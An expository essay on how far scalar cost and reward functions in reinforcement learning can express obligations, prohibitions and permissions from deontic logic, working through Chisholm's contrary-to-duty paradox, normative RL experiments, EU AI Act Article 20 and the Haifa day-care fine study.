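# What scalar cost functions cannot express about obligations and permissions

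## Norms, cost signals and what it means for one to express the other

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows when an action is obligatory, prohibited or permitted. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward or, with the sign reversed, to minimize a cost. Both fields offer a way to tell an agent how to behave, deontic logic through rules called norms and reinforcement learning through a cost function that assigns a number to each outcome or step. Researchers disagree about how much of a norm a cost function can express, partly because "express" can refer to several different relations between the two.

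A small lending library, for example, might have several kinds of rules. Borrowers must return a book within three weeks (an obligation), must not write in it (a prohibition), and may take it on holiday (a permission). A borrower who returns it late must pay a fine, a rule that applies only after someone has broken another rule. A further rule suspends the deadline in unusual circumstances, excusing a borrower who was in hospital on the due date. A cost function for borrowers would have to express all these rules as numbers, with one cost for each day of lateness and another for each pencilled note.

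### Standard deontic logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls standard deontic logic the most cited and studied system in the field. The system has one basic operator, O, and defines the other notions from it. O(A) means that it ought to be that A. A is forbidden when O(not-A) holds and permitted when it does not. Permission in this system is therefore weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. If the librarian crossed out the sentence about holidays, taking a book to the seaside would still be permitted, because no other rule forbids it.

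The system adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. Under the first axiom, if it ought to be that A implies B, and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B. Under the second, A and not-A cannot both be obligatory, so duties never conflict. The rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory, which logicians accept mostly for technical convenience.

A possible world is a complete way things could be. Relative to any given world, some possible worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. O(A) is true when A holds in every ideal world, and A is permitted when it holds in at least one. The semantics also requires that there always be at least one ideal world. This rules out conflicts, because O(A) and O(not-A) together would need an ideal world in which A was both true and false. In the library example, the borrower returns the book on time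 and free of notes in every ideal world. The borrower takes it to the seaside in some ideal worlds and keeps it at home in others, so the trip is permitted but not obligatory.

An equivalent account starts from a ranking of worlds, assumes that at least one world is as good as every other, and treats the top-ranked worlds as ideal. This brings the logic close to a cost function, which also ranks worlds by giving each a number, with lower numbers ranking higher. But standard deontic logic uses only the top of the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* point out that its semantics only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A world with one pencilled note and a world in which the borrower burns the book are therefore in the same class, although most cost functions would separate them. Standard deontic logic also lacks a special operator for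 conditional duties such as the fine. Later systems add one, O(A|B), for "if B, it ought to be that A".

The logician Anderson came even closer to a cost function. He defined O(A) as the claim that, necessarily, if A fails then some normative demand has gone unmet. The clause about the unmet demand is a violation condition for the whole set of rules, which is true exactly when someone breaks a rule. Written as 1 when true and 0 when false, it is already a cost function, though a very crude one.

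### The cost-minimising agent

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The corresponding cost function is c(s, a) = −R(s, a). A policy specifies how the agent chooses an action in each state. It is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state, and stationary if the choice of action depends only on the current state.

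For the borrower, a state might record the date, the whereabouts of the book and whether anyone has written in it. The actions might be to read, to write, to wait and to take the book back. A history of states and actions then has the total cost

c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a cost of 10 incurred five steps from now counts as about 5.9 today. Because outcomes also depend on chance (the bus may not run), the agent compares policies by their expected total discounted cost, and an optimal policy is one that minimizes it.

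A Markov cost depends only on the current state and action, a restriction that matters a good deal for norms. If the state doesn't record that the borrower has already renewed the book twice, the cost cannot depend on that fact.

### The reward hypothesis

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, though it got that name later. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* words it as the claim that goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization of" the expected cumulative sum of one scalar signal that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is true and following the library's rules counts as a goal, then some reward function represents those rules.

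Sutton still holds the reward hypothesis, which is one of three core principles of OaK, his proposed architecture for agents that learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*. Amii, the Alberta institute that hosted a talk on the design, published the talk in August 2025 on its page *The OaK Architecture* (2025). In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton described agents that invent their own sub-problems, still in pursuit of reward, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning,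 Fortune (2026) reported in September. The company's plan depends on what reward maximisation can achieve, so it could succeed even if some goals had no reward function.

Much of the theoretical work has shifted from whether the reward hypothesis is true to when it is true. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify everything a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. They found that, under a particular interpretation, it is true if and only if five conditions hold, according to a talk abstract by co-author David Abel for the University of Edinburgh's *IPAB Seminar* (2025). *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists these conditions as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference.

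Objections now tend to challenge either one of the theorem's conditions or the scope of the word "goal". *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* accepts the theorem on its own terms but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different way from the pursuit of a fixed objective. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, challenge the continuity condition by describing preferences about safety that violate it and that no single scalar represents. Other researchers use richer languages for objectives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the expressive power of 17 of them, including Markov reward, temporal logic and sets of several rewards.

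### Costs on whole outcomes and costs on steps

Four of the five conditions concern preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness requires the agent to compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Independence requires the agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Continuity requires that, if the agent ranks lottery q between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function on outcomes.

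An outcome here can be an entire history, from the day the borrower joins the library to the day the account closes. A cost on complete outcomes (a utility with the sign reversed) lets the designer assign any number to each history, so two histories that differ only in their last event can have unrelated costs.

The fifth condition breaks the number up into steps. Let e be one event and τ₁ and τ₂ two possible continuations. Temporal γ-indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. One of them yields e followed by τ₁ with probability 1/(1+γ), and τ₂ without e with probability γ/(1+γ). The other is the same with τ₁ and τ₂ exchanged. If utility has the step-by-step form u(e, then τ) = r(e) + γ·u(τ), both lotteries are worth

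[r(e) + γ·u(τ₁) + γ·u(τ₂)] / (1 + γ),

so the indifference follows. The converse is the substantial part: given the other conditions, this indifference forces utility into the step-by-step form.

Shakerinava and colleagues also use an axiom called memorylessness, under which no past event reverses a preference about the future, although an event may make the future irrelevant. The library's fine violates this axiom because paying is better than not paying after a late return, but worse after a punctual one, when payment is pointless. No cost that assigns one number to the event "pays" can fit both cases. A designer can fix this by splitting the event into "pays while owing" and "pays while owing nothing", which amounts to putting the debt into the state.

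Skalse and Abate prove a sharper version of the contrast. They consider someone who prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility over complete outcomes can represent this preference if it rises more and more slowly as the reward grows. No Markov reward can reproduce that curved utility when γ is at least 0.5, because any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories alike then have totals that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. The same theorem applies to a library that wants its penalty to grow with the square of the discounted number of late returns. The library could write the penalty as a cost on complete outcomes, but no Markov cost over the same states would reproduce it. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the histories that can actually occur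 allow any transformation, because only one path leads to each state and the state therefore already contains the history.

### Three senses of "express"

A claim that a cost can or cannot express a norm thus has to name the kind of cost. It also has to name the relation it means, and there are three candidates:

1. Optimum: the cost makes the right behaviour optimal.
2. Ranking: the cost ranks all behaviours correctly, or at least marks off exactly the acceptable ones.
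3. Verdicts: an observer can read back from the cost what the norm requires, what violates it, what it allows and what it excuses.

The optimum sense is easy to satisfy. For any stationary deterministic policy, a cost function can assign 0 to the action the policy names in each state and 1 to every other action. Following the policy then has a total cost of 0, and departing from it in any state the agent reaches has a positive cost. Skalse and Abate give this construction in an appendix, in terms of reward, and call the problem of expressing a task in this sense "rather trivial". However, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever a mixture of actions is optimal, each action in the mixture is also optimal by itself.

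The construction also requires a designer to work out beforehand which action complies with the library's rules in every state, then copy those actions into the cost. This is feasible in a known environment. But suppose the library tells borrowers never to take a book anywhere from which they could not return it by the due date. A designer with the bus timetable can work out which places to penalize, but a new timetable can make those penalties wrong. Skalse and Abate call such instructions modal because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They express a modal task as a reward that may depend on the transition function, and prove that in any given environment some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. No single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function never affects the ranking.

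The ranking sense matters because, as Skalse and Abate argue, training in any complicated environment will produce a suboptimal policy, so the reward has to favour better suboptimal policies over worse ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still. The all-or-nothing cost above has the same defect. A borrower who pencils one note and a borrower who tears out a chapter each incur a cost of 1, so an agent halfway through training gets no signal that pencilling is better.

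Markov costs often fail in this sense. Abel and colleagues studied three types of task: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of histories. For each type, they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward captures it. Skalse and Abate mention the example "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. They also show that a Markov reward can combine several rewards into one ranking only as a weighted sum. Markov rewards can capture other tasks, and Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward for a given task and environment or report that none exists.

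Reading verdicts back is a different matter again, and a better ranking does not guarantee it. Suppose the borrower's own expenses go into the same number as the library's penalties, as they must if the agent has only one number to minimise:

| What the borrower does | Verdict on the duty to return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the book on time, on foot | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Returns it on time, by taxi | Fulfilled | 5 |
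| Returns it late, on foot | Violated | 10 |
| Returns it late after a stay in hospital, on foot | Excused | 0 |

These costs correctly give a compliant outcome the lowest cost and rank taking the taxi above being late. Suppose we then derive the norms as standard deontic logic does, treating the lowest-cost outcomes as the ideal ones. Leaving the hospital aside, the only lowest-cost outcome is a punctual return on foot. Punctuality is therefore obligatory, which is correct, but so is walking, which no library rule mentions. This happens because the cost combines the library's demands with the borrower's preference not to pay for a taxi.

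A total of zero does not by itself mark compliance either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a utility only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor, so adding 3 to every row of the table does not change the agent's preferences. Someone has to record the convention that zero means "no violation" separately from those preferences.

The hospital row is a harder case. If the library considers an excused late return no worse than a punctual one, a correct ranking must give both the same cost. An observer who sees only the total then cannot tell an excused return from a punctual one. A designer could add a cost of 1 to the excused return to distinguish them, but the agent would then accept other costs to avoid an outcome the library does not consider worse. So wherever a norm assigns different verdicts to equally good outcomes, no single total can both rank the outcomes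 correctly and preserve the verdicts. This applies to costs on complete outcomes as well as to Markov costs.

This holds only for totals. Someone who sees the charge at every step could find a mark, such as a charge of 1 on the day of the excuse and a refund of 1/γ at the next step. The two cancel exactly in the discounted sum, so the mark would not affect the total that the agent minimises, and the observer would still need to know what it meant.

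## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Paying the library's fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists compensation, apology, punishment and damage control among the subjects that involve such obligations. Most people neglect a duty from time to time, and what they do next still matters. It also matters what a learning agent does after a violation, since it breaks many rules before it finds a good policy and may keep breaking some afterwards.

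In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent even a simple set of instructions that includes a duty arising when another is broken. A cost function can represent the same instructions if it can assign at least three different values.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's example concerns a man whose neighbours need help:

1. The man ought to go and help his neighbours.
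2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Sentence 3 is the contrary-to-duty obligation. Let g stand for "he goes", t for "he tells them", and an arrow for "if … then". The most literal translation into standard deontic logic is then O(g), O(g → t), not-g → O(not-t), and not-g. A contradiction follows in three steps:

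- O(g) and O(g → t) together give O(t), by the axiom that carries an obligation across an obligatory "if … then".
- not-g and not-g → O(not-t) together give O(not-t), by ordinary propositional logic.
- O(t) and O(not-t) cannot both hold, by the axiom that duties never conflict.

Dropping the axiom against conflicts does not help much. O(t) and O(not-t) still follow, although the man in the story does not seem to face a dilemma. Worse, t and not-t together imply every statement, so in this family of logics a single conflict makes everything obligatory.

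Another option is to change the translation. In sentence 2 the "ought" covers the whole conditional, while in sentence 3 it covers only the second half. A logician could treat the two sentences alike, or swap their forms:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | not-g → O(not-t) | Contradiction |
| g → O(t) | not-g → O(not-t) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(not-g → not-t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
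| g → O(t) | O(not-g → not-t) | Both of these things happen |

The redundancy in the second row arises because propositional logic counts a conditional as true whenever its condition is false. Since the man does not go, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is automatically true, and so is "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". In the third row, the man goes in every ideal world, so every ideal world satisfies any conditional that begins "if he does not go". That includes "if he does not go, he tells them", so this translation, like the one in the second row, loses the original instruction.

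The second row has another defect that logicians call the pragmatic oddity. It yields both O(g) and O(not-t), and standard deontic logic combines them into a duty to go without telling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone ought to keep a promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle of the gentle murder needs only one conditional norm. Smith ought not to commit murder, but if Smith does, Smith ought to do it gently. Smith does commit murder, so Smith ought to murder gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and in standard deontic logic the logical consequences of a duty are also duties, so Smith ought to murder, which contradicts the original prohibition. Some critics reply that the argument confuses the scope of "ought", and others reject the rule that passes duties on to their consequences.

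### Best worlds and the cost table

The logician Bengt Hansson in 1969, and later the philosopher David Lewis, used the whole ranking of worlds instead of only its top. On their account, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best of the worlds where B holds. An unconditional duty O(A) is the special case with no restriction on the worlds. If there are finitely many outcomes and each has a cost, O(A|B) is true when A holds in every outcome with the lowest cost among those that satisfy B.

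Chisholm's norms are now O(g), O(t|g) and O(not-t|not-g). Suppose a designer sets a penalty for breaking each one: a for not going, b for going without telling, and c for telling without going.

| Outcome | Norms violated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | None | 0 |
| Goes, does not tell | O(t\|g) | b |
| Does not go, does not tell | O(g) | a |
| Does not go, tells | O(g) and O(not-t\|not-g) | a + c |

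If a, b and c are all positive, all three norms are true. Going and telling has the lowest cost of all the outcomes, so O(g) holds. Among the outcomes in which the man goes, telling has cost 0 and not telling has cost b, so O(t|g) holds. Among the outcomes in which he stays at home, keeping quiet has cost a and telling has cost a + c, so O(not-t|not-g) holds. The fourth sentence is about which outcome occurs and places no condition on the costs.

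Conversely, any cost function on these four outcomes that satisfies the three norms must give going and telling the lowest cost, and must give staying at home without telling a lower cost than staying at home and telling. After subtracting a constant so that the lowest cost is 0, we can read off positive values for a, b and c. The norms are also independent of one another. As long as c is smaller than a, changing the sign of one penalty makes the corresponding norm false and leaves the other two true.

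A cost on whole outcomes expresses Chisholm's set in the ranking sense, because it ranks the outcomes so that each conditional norm is true. A Markov cost can do the same if the state records whether the man has already telephoned. The gentle murder case works the same way, with no murder at 0, a gentle murder at some positive cost and a brutal one at a higher cost. The lowest-cost murders are gentle, but the lowest-cost outcomes contain no murder, so no duty to murder follows.

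### What the norms leave open

The three norms do not determine whether b is larger than a. Suppose the man's telephone is dead, so he cannot tell his neighbours whether he is coming. He can turn up unannounced at cost b or stay at home at cost a. He ought to go if b is smaller and stay at home if b is larger, and he may do either if they are equal. Chisholm's sentences are compatible with all three answers, but any particular cost function gives only one, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A designer who writes down a = 5 and b = 8 has added, perhaps without noticing, an instruction to stay at home when the telephone is dead.

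A stronger interpretation of the duty to go would settle the question. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a town that bans dogs, requires a fence around any house that has a dog anyway, and wants no fence around a house without a dog. This example has Chisholm's structure, with "no dog" in place of "goes" and "no fence" in place of "tells". The paper interprets the ban as a preference that holds with everything else equal, so a house is better without a dog whether or not it has a fence. A house with a fence and no dog then ranks above a house with a fence and a dog, which corresponds to making b smaller than a.

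On Hansson and Lewis's account, the ban means only that the best houses have no dogs. Which interpretation is right depends on the norm. The stronger one fits a duty to go and help, announced or not, but not a duty to help properly or not at all.

### From the conditional duty to what he ought to do

The cost table also does not provide detachment, the step from a conditional obligation and its condition to an unconditional obligation. The best-worlds account does not let us combine O(not-t|not-g) with the fact that the man does not go to reach the natural conclusion that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. He tells them in the lowest-cost outcome overall, so the unconditional O(t) is true, and adding O(not-t) would bring back Chisholm's contradiction. The account avoids the contradiction, but it implies unconditionally that a man who is staying at home ought to tell his neighbours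 he is coming.

Loewer and Belzer observe in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that the paradox has prompted two quite different kinds of conditional-obligation operator, each capturing only part of what "ought" means. The best-worlds operator lets us infer O(t) from O(g) and O(t|g), where g is itself a duty, but it does not let us infer O(not-t) from O(not-t|not-g) and the fact not-g. An operator that allowed both inferences without restriction would produce the contradiction again.

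In practice, a cost-minimising agent can get from the conditional duty to the right action by ruling out unavailable options. While the man can still go, going and telling has the lowest cost. If the road floods, he can only stay at home, and keeping quiet has the lower cost of the two outcomes that remain. The flood changes which outcomes are available, but the cost function stays the same because the cost table does not record availability.

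The harder case is a man who could go but has decided not to. Carmo and Jones, whose 2002 system is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish facts that are fixed given what people have decided from facts that would be fixed whatever they decided. A conditional duty creates an "actual" obligation when its condition is fixed in the first sense, and an "ideal" obligation when its condition is fixed in the second. In both cases it must still be possible, in the corresponding sense, to fulfil the duty and to violate it. The man who has decided to stay at home therefore has an ideal obligation to go and to tell, and an actual obligation not to tell. The cost table gives the ideal obligation if we minimise over everything he could do, and the actual one if we minimise over only what is compatible with his decision.

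The encyclopedia raises two objections to this solution. "Ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, since the obligations appear to differ only in when they are in force. It is also unclear which obligation should guide action. They cannot both guide it, because no course of action satisfies both, and if neither guides it, the theory gives the man no advice.

The designer of a cost-minimising agent faces much the same problem. If the agent treats its own decisions as fixed facts, it can decide to stay at home and then need only keep quiet. If it treats them as open, it will always plan to go, even when experience shows that it won't go, and may telephone the neighbours because of that plan. The values of a, b and c do not determine which of these agents the designer should build.

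### Why two values are not enough

Anderson's violation condition gives a cost function with only two values, and no such function can satisfy all of Chisholm's norms. O(g) and O(t|g) together require going and telling to have a lower cost than every other outcome, so the other three outcomes must share the higher value. Staying at home quietly then has the same cost as staying at home after promising to come, which makes O(not-t|not-g) false. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 does not break this tie.

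Calegari and colleagues point out that a semantics that only separates ideal from non-ideal worlds cannot capture contrary-to-duty obligations. Someone who keeps the secondary duty reaches a better world, but still an imperfect one. Three cost values are enough for Chisholm's norms, but longer chains need more. For example, if a man who has falsely promised to come ought at least to ring back and cancel, the cost function needs a fourth value. A two-valued cost still succeeds in the optimum sense, because its only optimal outcome is that the man goes and tells. It fails once he is not going to do that.

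*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover during training to decide when to punish the agent. At each step, the prover receives facts about the current state, along with the norm base, which lists the norms that apply to the agent. If it can prove that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty, and otherwise it receives none. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best at avoiding punishment, because changing it multiplies every policy's total penalty by the same positive factor. The designer therefore does not have to tune the penalty, but also cannot use its size to distinguish between two actions that both receive it.

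Neufeld describes how this happens with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose the agent ought to take one action, ought to take a fallback action if it does not, and could also take a third action. The prover is initially not given the agent's action, so the fallback duty never applies. Supplying that information exposes another problem. The agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take the primary action implies a ban on both alternatives. The one-action rule allows no exceptions, and it overrides the fallback duty, which does allow them. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for the fallback as for the third action, and will choose whichever better serves its other goals.

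Temporal logic, a language for describing how events unfold over time, leads to a similar result. Engineers often use it to specify safe behaviour with a formula that is true of acceptable histories and false of all others. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a formula that is true exactly when the agent never violates any norm. They prove that removing a contrary-to-duty obligation from the norm base does not change the formula's meaning, if no other norms conflict with the two duties. Any history that satisfies the formula keeps the primary duty, so the secondary duty never comes into force. In the murder example, the formula amounts to "never murder", and the word "gently" has no effect.

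Neufeld and colleagues also try a weaker standard, which accepts a violation if the agent then fulfills the associated secondary duty. Under this standard, the primary duty is lost instead, except in special cases, such as when another norm depends on it. They find this acceptable for some legal arrangements based on compensation, but not for murder, because it would allow an agent to kill as long as it did so gently. In Chisholm's example, the strict standard assigns 0 only to going and telling. The weaker one also assigns 0 to staying home without telling, which makes O(g) false. These results concern a single formula that sorts histories into two classes, but several formulas, each with its own penalty, can produce more than two costs.

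### Counting violations and weighting them

The simplest repair is to count violations. A later version of the theorem-prover method does this for each available action, recording a violation whenever the prover can show that something is obligatory but cannot show that it is the case. In the cost table, this is the same as setting a, b and c all to 1, which gives costs of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The fallback action in Neufeld's example now counts as one violation and the third action as two. In a test game, an agent was supposed to avoid a certain area and, if bandits attacked it there, to negotiate. It learned to fight under the fixed penalty and to negotiate once it counted violations.

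This agent ranks its aims in a lexicographic order, so a lower-priority aim matters only between options that tie on every higher one. It first minimises the expected discounted number of steps that contain any violation, then the number of violations in the current step, and only then considers its original task. It can therefore prefer one step with five violations to two steps with one violation each, even though the total is higher. Whether that preference is right depends on the norms, and Chisholm's example does not settle it.

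The number of violations also depends on how a designer divides up the norms. If someone replaces "go and help your neighbours" with two entries, "go to your neighbours" and "help your neighbours", staying at home counts as two violations, while going without telling still counts as one. The man with the dead telephone, who could previously choose either option, now ought to go, although the rules require nothing new of him.

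A more flexible approach gives each norm its own penalty and adds them together, as in the original table with a, b and c. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses this approach, penalising violations rather than rewarding compliance. Rewards pose a particular danger for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the man earns a reward r for keeping quiet after he fails to go, staying at home quietly costs a − r. When r is greater than a, this is the lowest-cost outcome, and the man does best by breaking his first duty in order to keep his second. Penalties alone cannot create this incentive, because keeping the secondary duty only avoids a further cost.

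Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, applied separate penalties to neural-network agents playing Pac-Man. One set of norms banned eating ghosts and required an agent that ate one to give up a turn by stopping. A third norm conflicted with the ban: it required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, which created many occasions for the duty to stop. They trained the agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, and averaged the results over 20 trained policies for each.

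| Average per game | DQN, no norms | DQN, with norms | PPO, no norms | PPO, with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the ban on eating ghosts | 3.71 | 0.86 | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to stop after eating a ghost | 3.43 | 0.0 | 3.39 | 0.0032 |

The agents continued to eat about one ghost per game, as the third norm required, and almost always stopped afterwards. This is good evidence that a sum of penalties can teach a contrary-to-duty obligation in a fairly large environment. However, Neufeld and colleagues had to search for the penalty sizes, because the norms did not specify them. They tried 100 combinations for each set of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000, and scored the resulting behaviour with a measure they designed. To design it, they had to decide how much each norm mattered relative to the others and to the game score, and Chisholm's sentences do not settle that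 kind of decision.

### Article 20 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains several contrary-to-duty obligations. Under Article 20(1), a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk AI system it has put on the market does not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) puts this into Chisholm's form: systems ought to comply; if a system does not comply, its provider ought to take corrective action; if it does comply, the provider must not take corrective action; and this system does not comply.

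The corresponding costs are:

| | Corrective action | No corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| System complies | b | 0 |
| System does not comply | a | a + c |

According to a footnote in the paper, "need not" may be a better reading than "must not" for a system that complies. In the table, b is positive for "must not" and zero for "need not". If b is zero, the lowest-cost outcomes for a compliant system include both action and inaction, so neither is obligatory. The duties to comply and to correct a non-compliant system hold either way. Lawniczak also used Carmo and Jones's logic to encode selected contrary-to-duty obligations from the Act, and found that automated reasoning tools could work with them.

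In some of these obligations, one party breaks the primary duty and another party acquires the secondary duty. Article 36(4) concerns notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether AI systems conform. If a notified body no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. A cost function for the authority needs the penalty c for failing to act. It does not need a, the fixed charge for breaking the primary duty, because the notified body committed that violation and charging the authority for it would not affect the authority's choices.

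Article 20 also departs from Chisholm's pattern because its trigger is the provider's evidence of a violation, not the violation itself. If a system complies but its provider has good reason to think otherwise, the provider must take corrective action even though nobody has broken the primary duty. The "must not" reading would forbid that action, which is a strong reason to prefer "need not". Conversely, a defective system violates the primary duty even if its provider has no reason to suspect a fault. Article 20 does not yet require any action in that case, so the provider should not incur the penalty c for doing nothing. A cost function for Article 20 therefore has to distinguish eight outcomes, according to whether the system complies, whether the provider has reason to doubt that it does, and whether the provider acts.

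## Penalties, prices and the record of a violation

Chisholm's cost table turns each norm into a penalty for breaking it. Logicians had this idea long before anyone trained an agent with penalties. Anderson's 1958 definition of obligation refers to a sanction rather than an unmet demand. As Smiley summarises it in *Relative necessity*, an act is obligatory if omitting it entails that the sanction applies, and forbidden if doing it entails the same.

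### Anderson's reduction

Let S stand for "the sanction applies" and □ for "necessarily". Then O(A) means

□(not-A → S).

A is permitted when it is possible to do A without incurring S. The main principles of standard deontic logic now follow from the ordinary logic of necessity and one assumption, that the sanction is avoidable:

- If A and not-A were both obligatory, the sanction would follow whether A held or failed. It would then be unavoidable, which contradicts the assumption, so duties never conflict.
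- Suppose A is obligatory and so is "if A, then B". If B fails, either A fails too, which brings the sanction, or A holds without B, which also brings it. So B is obligatory.

To get a cost function, a designer replaces S with a numerical charge k. A is then obligatory exactly when every possible outcome without A includes the charge. Because S has no size, Anderson's definition leaves open whether avoiding it is worth the other costs of doing so. Replacing S with k settles this question, because the agent adds k to its other costs and compares the totals.

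The standard objection is that being punished and doing wrong are different things. A driver who parks illegally may escape notice, and a warden may fine a driver who has done nothing wrong. The first case is enough to refute the definition, because if even one illegal parker could escape, the sanction does not follow necessarily. The definition then implies that parking there was never forbidden.

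Defenders can interpret S more loosely. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, discusses what the constant might mean in systems where O(A) means that "the good thing" implies A. If S means that a demand is unmet, unpunished wrongs are no longer a problem, but checking who has been penalized no longer shows whether S is true.

### A fine of 50 and a fee of 50

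Suppose parking is forbidden on Mill Street, where a warden issues a fine of 50 to every driver who parks. Parking is allowed on Bridge Street, where every driver who parks pays a fee of 50. A driver going to either street can also park for free at the edge of town and walk. Avoiding the walk is worth 30 to the driver on an ordinary day and 80 with a heavy load.

On both streets, parking costs the driver 50, while walking costs 30 on ordinary days and 80 when there is a load to carry. The driver therefore walks on ordinary days and parks when carrying a load, whichever street it is. But parking breaks a rule on Mill Street and not on Bridge Street. No procedure can recover that difference from the cost function alone, because it would have to give different answers for the same input. This is a failure in the verdict sense, and it affects costs on whole outcomes as much as Markov costs. If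 S means "pays 50", Anderson's definition makes parking forbidden on both streets.

In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues against Hans Kelsen, who wrote that "Law is the primary norm which stipulates the sanction". On Kelsen's view, no law prohibits murder, and the law only directs officials to punish people who commit it. The law on Mill Street would then consist only of the charge of 50. Hart observes that if we remove the sanction from a criminal rule, an intelligible standard of conduct remains. He also compares a fine with a tax. Officials may collect the same sum in both cases, but only the fine involves an offence.

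Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, applied a similar distinction to the economics of law. A sanction is a burden for doing what is forbidden, while a price is a payment for doing what is allowed. According to a summary by Living Economics, a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone, and the jump disappears if a price replaces the sanction. The shape of a cost function can therefore be a clue to the norm behind it, but not a reliable one, since the flat fee on Bridge Street also jumps from 0 to 50, and a council could set a fine that rises by the minute.

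### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that people may treat a fine as a price comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents had to collect their children by four o'clock. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) had late pick-ups counted for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later without explanation, and counting continued for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine.

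| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Adding a charge for lateness to a fixed cost function cannot make lateness more attractive, so something else must have changed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents, whose contract did not mention lateness, may have feared something worse than a small fine, such as exclusion. A parent who saw a one-in-a-hundred chance of exclusion, and would have paid 5,000 shekels to avoid it, faced an expected cost of 50 shekels. If the fine convinced that parent that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, lateness had become cheaper. The second is that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a favour, to be accepted with restraint, and now saw it as a service they could buy.

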